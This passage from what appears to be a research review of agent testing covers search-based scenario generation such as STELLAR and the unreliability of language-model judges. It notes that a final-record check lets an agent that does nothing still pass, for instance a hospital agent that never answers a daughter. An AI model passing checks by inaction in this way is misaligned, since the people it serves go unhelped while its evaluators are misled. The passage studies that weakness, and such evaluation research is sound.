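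The transfer defect also exposed a limit of checks that look only at the final records. These checks showed a drop of 7 points, while scoring by a model that read the transcripts showed a drop of 22. An agent that does nothing passes a final-record check if the correct result is an unchanged booking. Similarly, the hospital agent would pass a check that the father's address stayed private even if it never answered his daughter.

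### Whether anyone has searched

None of the three value-conflict studies used search-based test generation. The researchers chose pairs of values, wrote scenarios and tested models, but they did not use the results to decide which scenarios to write next. The disagreement score could have been used to generate new questions, but they used it only to filter existing ones.

*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) applies search to text. It describes each test as a list of features, such as the type of restaurant a driver wants, the minimum rating and the politeness of the request. NSGA-II combines and mutates these lists, a language model turns each one into a sentence, and a language-model judge helps score the reply. Across a safety test of language models and two in-car assistants, the search found on average 2.5 times as many failures as the baselines, which included random sampling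 and a coverage-based tool. The failures were unsuitable recommendations and unsafe answers rather than wrong choices between duties.

For the hospital agent, the features could be the two values in conflict, the urgency of the request, the harm from disclosure, and where the father's note appears. A *quality-diversity* search would keep the most revealing scenario found so far for each pair of values and generate new ones from these. Yadav suggests such a search for ordinary defects but has not tested it. No published study appears to have applied evolutionary or quality-diversity search to moral conflicts in language-model agents.

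The judge would be a serious problem, because any search also collects scenarios that score high by mistake, and judges that disagree on more than a quarter of answers must make many mistakes. Before accepting a reported fault, a tester would need to check that a better action was available and have both a second judge and a person read the transcript.
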